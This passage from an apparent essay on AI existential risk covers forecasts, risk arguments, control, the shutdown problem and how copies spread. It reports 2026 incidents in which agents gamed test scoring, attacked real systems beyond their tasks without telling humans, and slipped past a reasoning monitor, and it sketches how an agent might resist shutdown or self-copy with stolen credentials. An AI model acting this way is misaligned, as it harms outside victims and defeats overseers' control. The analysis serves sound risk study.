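The tournament also included short-term questions, partly to find out whether people who answer them well hold particular views about extinction. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across this and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

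Both groups overestimated progress in clean energy, so neither was too cautious about technology in general. The experts, for example, predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that existing trends would continue, though the median of many forecasts was clearly more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

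The Institute found no support for the idea that the people who were less wrong about AI progress are also right about extinction. Accuracy on the early questions had almost no correlation with forecasts of any long-term risk. An earlier clue had pointed the other way, since participants who were best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of extinction. But superforecasters did well on that measure mainly by predicting one another, and many of them had been discussing forecasts together for years.

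Still, the superforecasters' underestimation of AI progress weakens one reason for their low extinction figures, which is the expectation that AI would advance slowly. It doesn't affect the argument that extinction is unlikely because killing everyone is hard. For a reader who now expects AI to replace most human labour well before 2070, the superforecasters' figure of 1 per cent is more relevant than their headline 0.38 per cent.

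### Newer surveys of experts

*Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute has since set up and surveys repeatedly over three years. The panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked about catastrophes, as the tournament defined them, but not about extinction.

The estimates depended heavily on how fast AI advances, something forecasters have recently got wrong. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and at 10 per cent if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The median expert attributed about 30 per cent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the slow case, and about two-thirds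 in the fast case.

The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller harm, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The superforecasters put it at 70 per cent and the experts at 62 per cent, so the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction do not come from a general belief that AI is safe.

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, of whom 1,321 answered a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. The same paper put an adapted version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk, and half answered about 50 per cent or more before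 the event began. The paper attributes much of the difference to who chooses to attend.

The latest survey of researchers concerns policy more than the probability of catastrophe. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent. Individuals also continue to give their own estimates, including one from a researcher at a leading company, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). That estimate is close to Ord's, but it is one person's opinion.

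### When the argument itself may be wrong

So far the estimates have been people's overall judgements. Scientists sometimes calculate a risk instead, and can arrive at a far smaller number. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that such a calculation gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that the calculation is right. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The chance of disaster is then

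P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The first product covers the case where the argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. Suppose physicists put the chance that a new particle collider will destroy the Earth at one in a billion. Their argument looks very solid, so an outsider puts the chance of a serious flaw at only one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster if there is such a flaw at one in a thousand as well. The first product is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the physicists' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

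A one in a thousand chance of error is not a harsh estimate for science. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff have good reason to be careful, yet they get the dose wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time.

Some people feared that a collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in the United States might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of the same. Physicists answered that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space. If these made dangerous strangelets, some would end up inside stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. From this, the physicists calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year. But their argument had around 30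 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the risk they had calculated.

The original safety case contained a mistake and had not properly established that the collider was safe. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than physicists had assumed. When they corrected for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider had probably been safe all along.

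Physicists made a better case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where the main fear was that it would create a black hole. They argued that any black hole would evaporate at once; that one which did not evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have revealed the danger; and that even a stable, neutral one would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed certain dense stars long ago. Each argument applies if the one before it fails, which reduces the chance that all of them are wrong. Ord and colleagues praised this approach but wanted more work on the chance of error before anyone treated the physicists' report as final. A single tiny probability does not give the same protection against error. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that one of the physicists spoke of a probability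 below 10<sup>-40</sup>, which is far smaller than the chance of a mistake in any human calculation.

When a risk estimate is close to zero, allowing for errors in the argument behind it nearly always raises it. A flawed argument can also overstate a risk, but an estimate that low can't fall much further. Ord and colleagues also answered the objection that this method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. They replied that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster by some unknown means, so the two risks cancel out.

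The formula affects the technologies in the table differently. If RAND's argument about nuclear weapons is sound, there is almost no chance that an AI could cause extinction with them, but there is a non-negligible chance that the argument is flawed. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that they misunderstood AI, and the risk is 1 per cent if they did, the estimate rises to about 11 in a million.

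Allowing for mistaken reasoning can also lower a high estimate. If there is an even chance that the reasoning behind Ord's 10 per cent estimate for AI is mistaken, and the risk is only 0.1 per cent in that case, the overall estimate falls to about 5 per cent. Even this much doubt only halves the estimate, whereas a small chance of error in a very low estimate can raise it many times over.

### What the numbers are good for

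Sceptics doubt that anyone can justify estimates as high as Ord's. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a series of essays called *Exaggerating the Risks*, examines the arguments behind several prominent estimates and finds too little evidence for figures that high. On this view, even an expert who puts the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 1 in 30 should explain in detail how it would happen.

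RAND's Vermeer objected in *Scientific American* that officials can't do much with typical forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100. Forecasters often put the chance between 0 and 10 per cent, a range that could justify either ignoring the danger or treating it as an emergency. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conceded in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to producing useful forecasts of existential risk, because the stakes are extreme and feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

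Defenders of the estimates reply that people have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials when they warned against the launch. Carrying on as before is also a choice, and it relies on an estimate of the risk, even if unstated. The need to decide is a good reason to make estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate.

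However, some decisions need less accuracy than Vermeer's objection implies. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce the risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their estimates of extinction from it differed by a factor of eight. The two groups disagreed only when asked to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of the risks. In their answers to that question after the tournament, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons and the second most to AI.

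A forecaster's temperament also affects the ranking of risks less than it affects the estimates themselves. People in the tournament who gave high figures for AI tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and pathogens too, so each figure partly reflects a general outlook, and comparing one person's answers with each other removes some of that effect. Wording, too, may affect the ranking less, since a change that shifts every answer in the same direction would alter the estimates but not their order. When the organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of the probability of extinction fell by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but nobody had tested this.

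The estimates agree on only part of the ranking. Ord, the superforecasters and the specialists all rate AI as a more likely cause of extinction or permanent ruin than nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. They did not reach this view independently, since the tournament's briefing on AI included earlier estimates. Both tournament groups rate AI about five times as likely a cause as nuclear weapons, while Ord rates it a hundred times as likely. The estimates also differ on whether nuclear weapons or pathogens rank second, and the superforecasters consider nuclear weapons more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe that humanity survives.

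## Who controls each technology, and when control passes out of human hands

Who controls each technology helps explain why the estimates rank AI above nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. People decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, but those who worry most about AI fear that AI systems will come to make the important decisions themselves.

### Where control ends for each technology

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The president confirms their identity with a code, the order passes down to the crews, and at least two officers must turn their keys together to launch a land-based missile. Many American weapons also have a permissive action link, a lock that stops the warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it had stationed weapons in allied countries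 where someone might have seized them. Other states rely more on discipline. A British missile submarine can fire without a code from land and carries a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

All these checks come before launch. A bomber crew can turn back until it drops its bombs, but nobody can call back a long-range missile, which reaches another continent in about half an hour. The Soviet Union came closest to automating the decision with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

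Whoever holds a contagious pathogen controls it until release. After that, infected people pass it on without meaning to, and the person who released it can't choose the victims or stop the spread. Health services can slow the disease once they detect it. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so an attacker who uses it decides roughly how large the attack will be. A self-replicating machine would be more like a contagious disease, unless engineers had designed it to need an ingredient they could withhold.

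Cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight would need an operator for as long as it continued. The particles fall out within a year or two, so aircraft would have to keep replacing them. If the results were bad, the operator could spray less the following year or stop, although a sudden stop would bring the warming back quickly.

Several parties control an AI model at once. The developer trains it, decides which requests it should refuse, and can withdraw a closed model from everyone. A cloud provider owns the computers and can cut off the account that rents them. The customer sets the task and decides which tools an agent gets, such as access to an email account. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and has the computers to run it takes over all these roles except the original training.

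This division of control mattered in July 2026, when AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The closed models' developers had kept control over how their models were used, but had turned away a legitimate user. GLM-5.2's developer had no control over Hugging Face's use of the model, and could not have stopped a criminal from using it in the same way.

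| Technology | Who starts it | When the starter's control ends | Who can stop it after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missile | A head of government, through military crews | At launch | Missile defences, which might stop a few |
| Contagious pathogen | The laboratory or attacker that holds it | At release | Health services, by isolating and vaccinating people |
| Self-replicating machine (hypothetical) | Its maker | At release, unless it needs a supplied ingredient | Possibly nobody |
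| Sunlight reflection | A government or company with suitable aircraft | When the flights stop, apart from particles already in the air | Nobody needs to, because the particles fall out |
| Closed AI model | The developer and its customers | If someone steals the weights, or if an agent acts where nobody is watching | The cloud provider, or the owner of a system under attack |
| Open-weight AI model | Anyone who runs a copy | For the developer, at publication; for a user, when they can no longer stop their own copy | Each user, for their own copy only |

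### What is new about AI

AI can have several controllers, just as a power station has an owner, a grid operator and a regulator, but unlike a power station it can make its own plans. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) conclude that the control problem, the difficulty of controlling a system more capable than its makers, is "distinctive of AI as a technology". The problem did not exist before people began to build intelligent systems.

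They think most of the other dangers resemble those of nuclear weapons. Developers racing each other may cut back on safety work, and AI that could track submarines would create the incentive to strike first that Bostrom described. The mere belief that a rival had such AI could be destabilising. Weapons that choose their own targets might make war easier to start. In each case people still make the fatal decisions, and AI is one of several causes.

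Their argument for the control problem has four premises:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive advantage over human intelligence.
2. People may not be able to control such a system.
3. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable system could have almost any goal.
4. Whatever its final goal, the system is likely to adopt certain intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, that conflict with human interests.

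It follows that people could build an AI system that threatens humanity. The system could kill people as a side effect, as in Bostrom's example of the calculating device, so it would not have to be malicious or conscious.

Some critics find it absurd that a superintelligent machine would cover the Earth with solar panels without realising that this was wrong. Defenders of the argument reply that the machine might realise it and carry on, because it could know a moral fact without caring about it. This reply shows that intelligence does not guarantee good behaviour, but it doesn't show that bad behaviour is likely. Vold and Harris themselves considered the risk very low, and thought it depended on what an advanced system would be motivated to do and how much it could change in the physical world. They also noted that the AI of 2021 could work only within narrow fields, which is not true of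 today's agents.

### The shutdown problem

A controller's last resort is to switch the system off. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) explains why this may be hard with a capable agent. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent must be competent because no company would want one that was safe only because it did nothing.

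Thornley's example of a system that would not resist shutdown is MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind. MuZero does not model the possibility that people could turn it off, and it has no means of stopping them. An agent that understands its situation and can act on the world might disable its shutdown button, make threats or copy itself to another server. Most goals would give such an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, even without a fear of death, because they are easier to achieve if it keeps running.

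A simple calculation shows how strong this reason can be. Let U be the value an agent places on continuing to run, and P the value it places on being shut down. If it leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability g. If it interferes, the probability falls to f. The expected values are

Leave the button alone: g × P + (1 − g) × U

Interfere: f × P + (1 − f) × U

Interfering raises the agent's expected value by (g − f) × (U − P). Suppose the agent values carrying on at 100 (U) and shutdown at 10 (P), and can reduce the chance of shutdown from 20 per cent (g) to 5 per cent (f). It gains 0.15 × 90, or 13.5, and will interfere if its losses from doing so are smaller than that. Its designers could reward it for shutting down, but if they made P larger than U, it would try to get the button pressed. The agent is indifferent to whether the button is pressed only if U and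 P are exactly equal, and a small change in how well its task is going would make them unequal.

This calculation assumes that the agent maximises expected value. Thornley proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. Roughly, an agent that prefers the button either pressed or unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Agents that distinguish between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have such a preference. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later, which is a problem because long projects require patience.

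The theorems apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, such as keeping the same preference between two options whatever else is available. A designer who wants a safe agent therefore has to find a condition that the agent can violate and still be useful. Thornley found no obvious candidate on a first look but thought the search worthwhile. The theorems do not show that current AI models meet the conditions, since these models are produced by a training process that their makers only partly understand.

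### What it means to be in control

Thornley asks whether people can stop a machine. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, begin instead with what people are trying to achieve. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition nobody controls the sunrise, which will happen anyway, and nobody can control a fair lottery by buying a ticket. Control has four requirements:

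- The controller can set goals and change them.
- The controller has a working control loop, which means that it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
- The controller has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call "requisite variety".
- The goals of the different parts of the system do not conflict too much.

An office heating system can fail because its controls are locked at one temperature, its thermostat breaks, its boiler is too small for a hard winter, or the tenants on two floors want different temperatures.

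People can also lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. If fake evidence made with AI flooded the courts, judges could no longer reliably settle cases, even though no AI system was running the courts. Chin and colleagues add that control always belongs to a particular party and exists at a particular level, so a company may have control while its customers do not.

A government that has just launched a nuclear missile can no longer change its goal, so it fails the first requirement. It may still be confident that the missile will hit the target, and so keep control over the narrower aim of destroying it. If its broader aim was to prevent nuclear war, it has lost control over that aim. The coded locks protect the narrower kind of control very well but the broader kind only in part, since they can't stop an authorised leader from making a terrible decision.

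Sunlight reflection has the advantage that its operator can change the goal every year, but the operator might still have rather little control over the climate, even with complete control over the aircraft. Feedback would be slow, because temperatures vary naturally and it might take years to tell what the particles had done. The operator also could not correct every side effect, since spraying could cool the planet without letting anyone choose where the rain falls. And governments would disagree about the right temperature.

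The definition is useful for finding where control failed, but it is too broad to identify an existential risk. Chin and colleagues' example is an airline chatbot that offered customers discounts against company policy, and they say losses of control in their sense have existed for a long time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for cases where regaining control of an AI system is impossible or extremely costly.

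### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily lost track of a large number of its own agents. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). For this investigation, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts.

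On 8 July, OpenAI began cybersecurity tests that launched tens of thousands of agents. Each was meant to break into a practice target by a prescribed method, without contact with the others. For an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, that method could not work. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another on a service they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

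The agents appear to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the secret text that counted as proof of success, but they believed a second check would read their transcripts and disqualify them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time labelled 97 as seeking information about the scoring or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

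The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they very rarely considered telling a human. Over 90 per cent of the agents active on the message board at the height of the attack took part. One agent refused because it judged the activity malicious, and another dropped a plan to email a real researcher for access to data after a fellow agent vetoed it as unethical, but neither decision stopped the attack.

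At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators think some outside process probably ended their runs, but do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI made the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about exposed credentials. As far as anyone has reported, Hugging Face was the first to stop the attack on purpose, and it did so before it knew whose agents they were.

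The control loop of Chin and colleagues helps to explain what went wrong at OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents but did not realise that it needed to. The company's sensing had worked at least once, on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier group of agents. Staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and decided that they did not need to stop it. In early July, after agents had overloaded the shared service, OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents did not see the significance of the agents' communication at that time.

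The incident is weak evidence about whether agents resist shutdown, because nobody is known to have warned them that they would be shut down. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their own scores, to give the others useful information. This fits Thornley's argument that an agent wants to keep running only because that usually helps its goal. The agent may stop if stopping serves the goal better, but that doesn't mean it would stop when a person asked.

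This was not a loss of control in the narrower sense either. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the internal model behind most of the attack, and cut off its researchers' access to it. In their investigation, Wijk and colleagues had to hand much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Anthropic's four cases

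OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations, and in September the company disclosed a fourth case. The four cases involved seven runs. In each run, a single agent had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a fictional target. The agent was told it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

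| Model | What it did | How the case ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The package website's automatic security removed the package after about an hour |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | The model recognised that the company was real and carried on in all four runs |
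| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model concluded that the company was real and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic discovered the January break-in in August |

In July, Anthropic thought these were mainly operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had changed its mind and identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise.

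The evidence against Mythos 5 is the most worrying. Researchers restarted it from points in the original run and edited what it saw to make it more obvious that it was on the real internet. It more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop offers limited reassurance, because it continued the attack in most reruns. In a simulation of its case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time.

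Human supervision of thousands of agents depends on automated monitors, which can also be fooled. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Other safeguards, which Anthropic had switched off for the tests, would have blocked the attack. The company agreed to give METR access for an independent investigation, which could check Anthropic's account of its own models.

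### Is full control possible, and would it be enough?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy believes that no such repairs can ever be sufficient. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that people can make advanced AI safer but never fully safe, and that anything less than full safety is inadequate for existential risks. He accepts that simple programs are controllable. A programmer can check every line of a program that plays noughts and crosses. His claim is about a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, which he chose as the hardest case.

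Yampolskiy illustrates the difficulty with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car under explicit control stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. A car with more freedom to interpret the order waits for a safe place. One that infers what the passenger wants might drive to the next rest stop, and one that has taken over the decision might drive to a gym because exercise would do the passenger good. The car that obeys literally is dangerous, and the others are safer only to the extent that the passenger gives up control and the car judges correctly.

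This trade-off is real, but it does not establish that the risk is high. Every technology has some chance of failing, and a small chance is very different from a large one. The argument is also limited by its choice of the hardest case, a self-improving superintelligence. A method for controlling such a system would probably control weaker ones too, but the lack of such a method does not mean that weaker systems are uncontrollable. Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone might think of, and a single counterexample would refute it.

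Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take nearly the opposite view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. Institutions decide how much power to give an AI system, however intelligent it is, and they usually extend it slowly. A bank or hospital tests a new system on unimportant work before trusting it with anything serious. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI with familiar methods, such as giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring it and building in automatic cut-offs. They expect supervising AI to become a growing share of human work. They also expect companies with poorly controlled AI to lose business in many fields, because their products would be unreliable.

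The 2026 incidents partly support this view. The damage was limited, and ordinary computer security at Hugging Face and the package website did much to contain it. Keeping the test machines off the internet would have prevented Anthropic's four cases. But the argument assumes that institutions know what access they have given, and in these incidents two of the companies with the most expertise in AI did not. Both found out afterwards, Anthropic months later in at least one case. The view also relies on slow adoption, which does not protect anyone from agents that a developer runs inside its own laboratory.

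In a 2025 essay on existential risk from superintelligence, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues that the debate about rogue systems distracts from the main danger, which is the power that advanced AI will give people. A system that understands the world deeply enough to cure diseases would probably also make it easier to create terrible weapons. Making AI obedient does not remove that danger and may increase it, since obedient systems are more useful and so attract more investment. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to make AI do what its users want.

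Nielsen's argument depends on whether there are weapons that are easy to make once someone has found the method, as Bostrom supposed when he compared inventions to balls in an urn. It also depends on whether developers can refuse dangerous requests without losing control of the weights. If such weapons exist and refusals fail, solving the shutdown problem will not be enough. A customer could ask a perfectly obedient model to help design a pathogen, and would control the model throughout but the pathogen only until its release.

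## How copying and spread make a technology harder to stop

How hard it is to stop every copy of a technology depends on who owns the copies, what they have in common and whether they can multiply without help.

### Sites, owners and copies that multiply

Some technologies run at many sites under one owner. The developer of a closed AI model may run thousands of copies in a dozen data centres, but can withdraw them all with one decision. The number of sites matters more when an outsider, such as a government, tries to stop the model against the developer's wishes.

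Other technologies have many owners, and someone has to persuade or force each of them to stop. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and far more laboratories hold dangerous pathogens. An open-weight AI model can gain owners very quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because it lacked the computers to serve them. Krywko writes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot planned to publish the weights within days, which would let K3 spread far beyond the company's computers and control.

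Contagious pathogens and self-replicating machines make new copies without anyone deciding to copy them. So does a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another by itself. A file of AI weights stays where it is until a person or a program copies it, but an AI agent that could copy its own weights to other computers and run them would behave much more like a worm.

### The chance of stopping every copy

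Suppose n copies of something are running, and a defender stops each one with probability q, independently of the others. The chance of stopping all of them is q<sup>n</sup>, which falls quickly as n grows.

| Number of copies (n) | Chance of stopping all if q = 0.99 | Chance of stopping all if q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |

Cutting the failure rate to a tenth only offsets a tenfold increase in copies. For an even chance of stopping all 1,000 copies, the defender would have to fail no more than about once in 1,440 attempts.

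How serious it is to miss a few copies depends on the technology. With q at 0.99, an average of ten copies in 1,000 survive. Ten metal-stamping machines left running would do little harm. Ten surviving copies of an AI model's weights would be more serious, because the owner of any one of them could make as many more as they liked.

The formula also assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which is often untrue. Copies of an AI model may share a power supply, a type of chip or a cloud account. Suppose all 1,000 copies run in one cloud account, and closing the account works 99 per cent of the time. The chance of stopping every copy is then 99 per cent, compared with 0.004 per cent if the attempts were independent. The average number of survivors is still ten, because there is a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 survive.

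More generally, if a shared weak point lets the defender stop everything at once with probability c, and the defender otherwise has to go copy by copy, the chance of complete success is

c + (1 − c) × q<sup>n</sup>

When n is large, the second term almost vanishes and the result depends on c. A defender facing thousands of copies gains more from finding a weak point they share than from getting slightly better at stopping single copies. Anyone who wants the copies to survive will spread them across different companies, countries and power grids to avoid shared weak points.

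### When copies make more copies

If copies multiply by themselves, the number at the start matters less than the speed at which they multiply. Let N be the number of copies, r the number of new copies that each one makes per day, and k the share of copies that defenders remove per day. Then

dN/dt = (r − k)N

The number of copies grows exponentially if r is larger than k and shrinks exponentially if k is larger. Suppose each copy makes a new one every ten days on average, so that r is 0.10. If defenders remove 8 per cent of the copies a day, the number doubles about every 35 days. A modest increase in removal, to 12 per cent a day, makes it halve about every 35 days instead.

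This is better for the defender than q<sup>n</sup>, since nobody has to catch every copy at once. But at 12 per cent a day, getting from a million copies down to the last one would take nearly two years, and if the defenders gave up halfway the number would climb again. Epidemiologists call the ratio r/k the reproduction number, which is how many other people each case infects on average. Vaccination lowers r and isolating the sick raises k, and an epidemic shrinks once the ratio is below one.

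In reality r and k change, as they did for rabbits in Australia. In 1859 a landowner in Victoria released about two dozen rabbits for shooting, and by the middle of the twentieth century there were hundreds of millions, despite guns, poison and long fences. In 1950 government scientists released the myxoma virus, which at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within two years the population fell from some 600 million to about 100 million. The surviving rabbits then passed on their resistance, milder strains of the virus spread, and by the early 1990s there were 200 million or more. The virus had removed rabbits much faster than they could breed, but not for long enough to eradicate them.

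### A botnet that fell and a worm that lingered

Computer security offers cases closer to AI. A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. In August 2023 the United States and six European countries took down a botnet called Qakbot, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The FBI redirected the botnet's traffic through its own servers and used them to make the infected computers download a program that removed Qakbot, according to SC Magazine. Because the computers all received commands through the same channel, whoever controlled that channel could stop them together, without visiting each owner.

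Such a victory may not last, because the people who wrote a program keep their know-how even after it is removed from every computer. An earlier operation had disrupted Emotet, a botnet that had infected more than 1.6 million computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. ITPro's *Qakbot forced offline, but history suggests it probably won't be forever* reports that Emotet returned less than a year later and was soon attacking hundreds of thousands of users a day.

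The Conficker worm was harder to remove, even though its makers abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) traces its history. The worm appeared in November 2008 and entered Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. It spread very quickly because a third of all machines still lacked the fix in January 2009. It also switched off Windows updates and popular antivirus programs, which kept k low in the formula.

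Every day, infected machines tried to contact 250 new internet addresses that the worm generated from a formula. The attackers needed to register only one of these to send new orders, while the defenders had to block them all. If the defenders had a 99.9 per cent chance of blocking each address, they would have had about a 78 per cent chance of blocking all 250 on a given day. In March 2009 the defenders made two small mistakes, and the attackers used them to update part of the botnet to a version that tried 50,000 addresses a day. To have the same 78 per cent chance against this version, the defenders would have had to miss no more than about one address in 200,000.

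They largely succeeded anyway, because registries manage all internet addresses and can block thousands of them in advance. The registries had formed a working group with Microsoft and antivirus companies, and the group cut the attackers off from most of the machines. But Conficker accepted only instructions with its makers' digital signature, so the group could not order it to delete itself the way the FBI later did with Qakbot.

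The remaining work had to be done machine by machine, and it went slowly. Senki's *Conficker Working Group* reports over seven million infected systems in late October 2009. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million still infected about five years later. The number halved roughly every 21 months if the two counts are comparable, but they may not be, because researchers count internet addresses and one machine can appear under several. Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect. Conficker disappeared even more slowly than people replaced computers running the old Windows XP. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* counts over 2.5 million successful infections in 2017.

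A leading AI model could not spread in this way today. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, has 3 trillion weights. At one byte each, the file would be 3 terabytes. Downloading it over an ordinary home connection of 100 megabits per second would take nearly three days, and running it would take about 40 chips with as much memory as Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Conficker could infect almost any neglected office computer, but a self-copying version of Kimi K3.1 Pro would need expensive hosts, whose owners would probably notice if the machines stopped doing their normal work.

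An agent could get round this by copying only its instructions and memory, a few megabytes of text, and using stolen passwords to run them on a model in someone else's data centre. The agent would then be easy to copy but would depend on the company that hosts the model, much as Qakbot depended on its command servers.

### Uranium, DNA and chips

If making a technology takes a scarce ingredient, whoever controls that ingredient can limit how many makers there are.

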